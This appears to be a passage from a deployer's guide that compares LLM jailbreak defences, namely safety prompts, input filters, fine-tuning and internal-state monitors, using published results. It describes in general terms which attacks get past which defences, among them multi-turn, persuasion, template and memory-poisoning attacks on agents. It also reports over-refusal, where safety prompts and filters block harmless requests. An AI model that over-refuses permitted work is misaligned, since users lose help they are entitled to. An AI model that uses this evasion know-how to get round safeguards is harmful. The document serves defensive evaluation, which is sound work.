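To tell whether a model is ignoring a safety prompt or misapplying it, a deployer can send the same two sets of requests with and without the prompt. One set should contain harmful requests. The other should contain harmless requests that touch on the same subjects or use the same words, since ordinary questions rarely trigger over-refusal.

If adding a safety prompt changes neither the unsafe rate nor the rate of refusing harmless requests, the model is probably ignoring the prompt. This test works only if the unsafe rate starts well above zero, because otherwise it has little room to fall (the floor effect). The test also needs enough requests. With 100 harmful requests, a fall in unsafe answers from 40 to 33 is about the size of the typical chance error. With 1,000 requests, a fall from 400 to 330 would be about three times the typical chance error.

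A useful follow-up is to give the model a rule unrelated to harm, such as not discussing sport, and have a user ask about sport. A model that breaks this rule too is not giving the system prompt enough weight. It may then help to move the prompt to where the developer recommends, restate it after the user's message or word it more firmly, as these changes helped several models in the tests above. A model that keeps the sport rule but still answers harmful requests is following the system prompt in general, so it more likely doesn't recognise the requests as harmful or has never learned to refuse them. Firmer wording is less likely to fix that.

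A jump in refusals of harmless requests suggests that a model is misapplying the safety prompt. If the unsafe rate also falls, the prompt has probably made the model more cautious about everything. If the unsafe rate stays high, as it did for medgemma-4b-it, the model is refusing the wrong requests. Reading a sample of the refused requests helps find the trigger. When most of them contain the same alarming word, the model is reacting to that word, and repeating the safety instruction or making it firmer would probably cause more refusals.

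## How safety prompts compare with input filters and fine-tuning

If a model ignores or misapplies a safety prompt, rewording the prompt does not always help. The deployer can instead put an input filter in front of the model, or fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests. The best choice depends heavily on the model, because safety prompts rely on its prior safety training much more than the other two methods do.

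A safety prompt relies on the main model alone to recognize that the instruction applies to a request and then refuse it.

An input filter acts outside the main model. It reads the request first and either passes it on or returns a stock refusal. The main model never sees a blocked request, so it makes no difference how that model would have answered. Suppose a filter blocks a share c of harmful requests, and is as likely to miss the ones the main model would answer as the ones it would refuse. An unsafe rate of p0 then falls to

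p0 × (1 − c)

The relative reduction is c for every main model, whether or not anyone has trained it to refuse.

Adversarial fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model to refuse, whereas a safety prompt relies on refusal behavior the model has already learned. Developers must repeat the fine-tuning for every new model.

### The same defences on two models

Xu and colleagues compared the defences most directly. They applied each one separately to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are similar in size but not in safety training, and attacked both models with 13 kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the relative reduction in attack success, averaged over the 13 kinds.

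| Defence | Type | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | safety prompt | 31% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | input filter | 69% | 58% |
| Hidden State Guard | input filter | 88% | 92% |
| CircuitBreaker | fine-tuning | 71% | 77% |

Llama Guard is a Meta classifier that several studies also use as a judge. Hidden State Guard runs the request through a model with 7 billion weights and classifies the resulting internal state. CircuitBreaker is a fine-tuning method that targets a model's internal states.

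The Self-Reminder's result differs by 60 points between the two models, while no other defence's result differs by more than about 10. Mistral's higher baseline cannot explain this, because a high baseline tends to lower relative reductions and would have lowered them for all four defences.

Llama Guard did somewhat worse on the better-trained model, which the simple formula does not predict. For two kinds of attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, it stopped 25% and 31% of the successful attacks on Mistral but none of those on Llama 3. One possible reason is that a stronger model forces the attacker to disguise the request better, and a disguise good enough for Llama 3 also gets past the filter. If so, the filter's misses are related to the main model's, and the filter helps less as the main model improves.

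None of these defences worked well against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The largest reductions were 63% on Mistral, from fine-tuning, and 62% on Llama 3, from the Self-Reminder. Hidden State Guard stopped almost everything else, but it reduced this attack by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3, and it was also weak on harmful requests in other languages.

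### Filters and fine-tuning on weak small models

Wang and colleagues found that their 59 small models gained little on average from the Self-Reminder. They also tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a version of Meta's filter with 1 billion weights, which cut the success rate of most attacks to about half of the baseline. It reduced the success rate of one attack, which buries the request in an elaborate template, by only 2%. The researchers suspect that the deceptive material in the template confused the filter.

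A simpler filter blocks any request that contains a stretch of statistically unusual text. It nearly eliminated attacks that append machine-generated strings but had almost no effect on attacks written in natural language. Both filters let through requests that read like ordinary prose, though their gaps otherwise differ.

The researchers also tried splitting the words of each request into unusual pieces before the model reads them. This cut the success rate of most attacks to around 20%, partly by making requests unintelligible. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. The splitting would garble legitimate requests too. Attacks still succeeded 20% to 60% of the time on some weak families, such as StableLM, perhaps because disrupting a jailbreak leaves behind a plain harmful request, which these models often answer.

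Fine-tuning did far more for the weakest models. Wang and colleagues chose three with high attack success rates: two H2O-Danube3 models with 500 million and 4 billion weights, and a StableLM 2 model with 1.6 billion. They trained each to refuse a changing pool of jailbreaks produced by the template attack that Llama Guard had missed. The average attack success rate across 12 kinds of request, including plain harmful ones, fell from 58% to 10%.

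The protection extended to attacks similar to the one used in training but was weaker against less similar ones. The template attack used in training stopped working, as did most other attacks that rely on long templates or machine-generated strings. The success rate fell from 81% to 21% for an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, and from 50% to 19% for one based on persuasion. A multi-turn attack still succeeded about 43% of the time, roughly as often as before. Wang and colleagues did not test the filters or the Self-Reminder against the multi-turn attack because those defences work on a single prompt.

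Anyone who fine-tunes this way should check the result for over-refusal.

The benefit of fine-tuning can also carry over to new harmful requests. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, to check whether newer models were safer only because they had been trained on it. Average attack success against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench fell from 56% to 36%, and against Mistral-7B on a new set of requests from 55% to 37%. (The published figures for the other two combinations, Qwen on the new set and Mistral on HarmBench, are identical for all 13 attacks after fine-tuning, so one set is almost certainly a copying mistake.) Both models remained easier to attack than the best newer ones.

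A deployer may be able to use a model that its developers have already fine-tuned for safety. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, had an average attack success rate of 29%. RealSafe-R1 and STAR1, two models of the same size whose training included examples of reasoning about safety, had rates of 2% and 7%. Such models cost a deployer nothing extra, but the 8-billion-weight RealSafe model in the student experiment refused almost every borderline harmless request.

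### A small model that already refuses

The comparison comes out differently for a model with good safety training. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model with half as many weights. They used XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that look alarming. They then attacked Llama with nine kinds of jailbreak on 50 harmful instructions. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the researchers also checked the jailbreak results by hand.

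The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the defences in it retrains the model.

| Defence | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Refused harmless requests | Successful jailbreaks | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self-Reminder | 2.0% | 22.0% | 6.4% | 14.7 s |
| Goal Prioritization | 0% | 17.6% | 6.2% | 14.3 s |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 15.5 s |
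| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 46.8% | 21.1% | 19.2 s |
| Robust Aligned | 0% | 100% | 6.7% | 30.9 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 14.2 s |

The Self-Reminder barely reduced unsafe answers to plain harmful requests, from about five to four, because there were few to begin with. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 20 to 55.

The same reminder cut successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B by four-fifths. The success rate fell from 76% to 20% for the attack that was most effective without the reminder, and from 40% to 0% for one that encodes the request. Niloy and Rahaman also found a large drop for this model, though with a more specific prompt and only 20 requests. A deployer of this model who tests a safety prompt only on plain requests would discard it, while testing only on jailbreaks would miss the extra refusals.

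Mia and colleagues rank the defences by an overall score for security, usefulness and speed. Llama with no defence came second, but this ranking may understate its need for one, because the score uses only the XSTest results and so leaves out the attacks on which Llama was weakest.

The Self-Reminder suited Qwen3.5-4B better. Unsafe answers to plain requests fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 2.4% to 4.8%, and the judge rated the answers to harmless requests more useful than before. Goal Prioritization, a safety prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, did better than the Self-Reminder on Llama and worse on Qwen.

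SafeProbing, which monitors the model's internal state while it generates text, had the best balance on Llama between blocking jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. It let through fewer jailbreaks than either safety prompt and refused fewer harmless requests than the undefended model. But it needs access to the model's internals, and it doubled Qwen's response time.

### Filters that block harmless requests

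Prompt Guard, an input filter, stopped every jailbreak on Llama, but it also rejected every harmless request on both models. Robust Aligned, which appears to drop random parts of a request and check whether the model still answers, rejected every harmless request too. When a classifier rejects everything, a badly set threshold or a fault in the setup seems a more likely cause than a property of the filter.

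A second study had the same problem with a different filter, Llama Guard. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested defences on 33 open models with 0.5 to 35 billion weights. Llama Guard cut the share of very harmful answers from 49.8% to 6.0%, but the average score for answers to mostly innocuous questions from Quora fell from 8.62 to 1.10 out of 10. The researchers say the result may depend on their thresholds and implementation.

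By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that Llama Guard had little or no effect on Llama 3's accuracy in mathematics and logic. The method behind Robust Aligned also looks much better in tests by Reš and colleagues, where it lowered the score on harmless questions by only 0.34 points. How much a filter interferes with harmless requests therefore depends on how the deployer sets it up, and a published success rate is of little use until the deployer has tested the filter on its own users' harmless requests.

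Some filters also depend on the main model more than they appear to. Erase-and-Check removes parts of a request and checks whether what remains is harmful. With it, Llama 3.1 8B refused 46.8% of the harmless requests and Qwen3.5-4B only 2.8%. A separate classifier would have rejected the same requests with either model. Xu and colleagues list the method as needing no extra model, which suggests that the main model does the checking. If so, the filter inherits the main model's judgement, including its tendency to over-refuse.

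### One safety prompt on 33 models

Reš and colleagues tested only one safety prompt, Goal Prioritization, and not the Self-Reminder. They pooled the results for all 33 models and 22 kinds of jailbreak. A judge scored how fully each answer met the harmful request, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

With the safety prompt, the average score fell only from 6.65 to 5.98, but scores moved toward both ends of the scale. Scores of 0 to 2, which are close to refusals, rose from 6.1% of answers to 31.9%, and scores of 8 to 10 rose from 49.8% to 54.8%. Scores in between fell from 44% to 13%. The safety prompt seems to have turned many partial answers into refusals and some into fuller answers.

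The pooled figures do not show whether this happened within each model or whether some models began refusing while others complied more. The second is plausible, since Goal Prioritization reduced successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B from 34.0% to 6.2%. However, the two studies used different attacks and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The prompt also lowered the average score for answers to harmless questions from 8.62 to 5.70, which the researchers attribute to excess caution.

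AlcaTRAz, the researchers' own defence, inserts punctuation marks into the request to disrupt a jailbreak's wording. The researchers chose the marks and positions once, by automated search, and used them on every model. Very harmful answers became less common, but 26.9% of attacks still drew one. The score on harmless questions fell only to 8.35. AlcaTRAz had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73.4% of the pairings of model and attack, against 3.0% for Goal Prioritization. That makes it a stronger general-purpose defence than this safety prompt.

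### What each defence costs to run

In tests by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning added 0.2 seconds to each request and no extra tokens. The Self-Reminder added 1.4 seconds and used no extra memory. Llama Guard added 0.8 seconds but needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, and Hidden State Guard added 3.2 seconds and needed about 6 gigabytes.

Memory matters most for small models, because people often choose them to run on phones and other devices with limited memory. Even Llama Guard 3-1B, an input filter, is more than seven times the size of the smallest of the 59 models Wang and colleagues studied. A safety prompt fits on any device that can run the model. So does a fine-tuned version of the model, since all the extra computation happens before deployment.

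### Agents need checks in more than one place

An input filter checks what the user sends, but an agent also reads web pages, tool results and its own stored notes, any of which can contain harmful instructions. Mia and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B writing the final answers and Qwen3.5-4B choosing the tools.

One attack on the agent's planning raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, although only 11.5% of the final answers were harmful. The Self-Reminder left both figures almost unchanged, at 89% and 11.5%. Erase-and-Check lowered harmful final answers to 1.9% but left 90% of the plans unsafe. Having the model check its own finished answers removed every harmful one, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe and the time per task rose from 122 to about 500 seconds.

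Another attack planted harmful material in the agent's memory. Self-Reminder and Erase-and-Check each lowered harmful final answers from 17.3% to 5.8%, but more than 90% of the stored material remained unsafe under both. These rates seem to come from only about 52 tasks, so small differences between defences mean little, but the gap between the final answers and the earlier steps is too large to be chance. If an agent can send emails or delete files, a check on the user's request or the final answer can miss the harm.

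### When a second layer adds protection

Xu and colleagues applied each defence alone and call combinations an open problem. Their figures still allow an estimate of what two layers would do. If a safety prompt removes a share r of successful attacks, a filter removes a share c, and the two fail independently, the share that gets through both is

(1 − r) × (1 − c)

Applied to each of the 13 attacks and then averaged, this gives the following.

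| Defences | Successful attacks that remain: Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder alone | 69% | 9% |
| Llama Guard alone | 31% | 42% |
| Both | 24% | 5% |

Nearly all the protection comes from the filter on Mistral and from the prompt on Llama 3. On Mistral, keeping Llama Guard but replacing the Self-Reminder with fine-tuning would leave about 12% of attacks successful.

These estimates are probably optimistic, because the two layers may fail on the same requests. The results on Mistral suggest some overlap, since four of the 13 attacks account for about three-quarters of the requests that would get through both the Self-Reminder and Llama Guard. These four include the multi-turn attack, the persuasion attack and one that rewrites the request repeatedly. Both defences handle them badly, so a third layer of a similar kind would not help much.

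Combining defences adds protection when they work on different things. An input filter checks the request, fine-tuning changes how the model responds and an action check covers what the agent does, so each misses different problems. Order may also matter, because fine-tuning teaches a weak model refusals that a safety prompt can then elicit. A prompt that was useless before fine-tuning may therefore be worth testing again afterwards.

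Refusals of harmless requests also add up. If a safety prompt refuses a share a of them and a filter a share b, independently, users lose a share

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

With the Self-Reminder, Llama 3.1 8B refuses 22% of harmless requests. Adding a filter that wrongly blocks 10% would raise the total to about 30%. Prompt-based defences generally weaken once attackers adapt their jailbreaks to them, so even the figures for a single defence are best read as upper limits on its protection.

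### Choosing for a weak, a strong and a frontier model

A deployer with a weakly trained model should first check whether a better-trained model of the same size would do the job. If not, either fine-tuning or a separate input filter can stop most jailbreaks. On Mistral 7B, the best filter, Hidden State Guard, did better than fine-tuning overall (88% against 71%) but worse against the multi-turn attack. Training data for fine-tuning should include multi-turn attacks, because training on a single kind of attack did almost nothing to stop them. A deployer who cannot fine-tune has to rely mainly on a filter. A safety prompt is easy to try, but nobody should rely on it for a model that answers half of all plain harmful requests.

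For a strong small model such as Llama 3.1 8B, whether to add a safety prompt depends on who the users are. The Self-Reminder prevented about 28 harmful answers per hundred jailbreaks and added 14 refusals per hundred harmless requests that sound alarming. The added refusals outnumber the prevented answers once such harmless requests are more than twice as common as jailbreaks, which they probably are on a health or legal advice service. A public chatbot that attracts jailbreak attempts is more likely to benefit. If the prompt causes too many refusals, the deployer can try another wording or a separate filter before giving up on extra protection.

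The filter tests above all used open models with at most 35 billion weights, which makes frontier models harder to advise on. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on larger models with no defence added. On average, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, 23% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% against both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, the same as for Mistral 7B. These models are now one to two years old, but the results show that a large model can be weak against attacks. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are public, so a deployer with enough computing power could fine-tune them.

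Deployers who rent a frontier model usually control only the prompt and any filters they add around the model. A safety prompt written for that model is a sensible start, because in a test without jailbreaks, Anthropic's product prompt removed most of its own models' unsafe answers and added few refusals. A filter could help against jailbreaks, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 80% of the time with an attack that hides the request inside an innocent-looking task.

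A frontier model refuses most obvious harmful requests, so the ones it answers tend to be well disguised, and a much smaller filter may miss them too. A filter that catches 95% of a standard list of harmful requests could therefore add almost no protection. Before adding one, a deployer should measure how many of the harmful requests its model actually answered the filter would stop.
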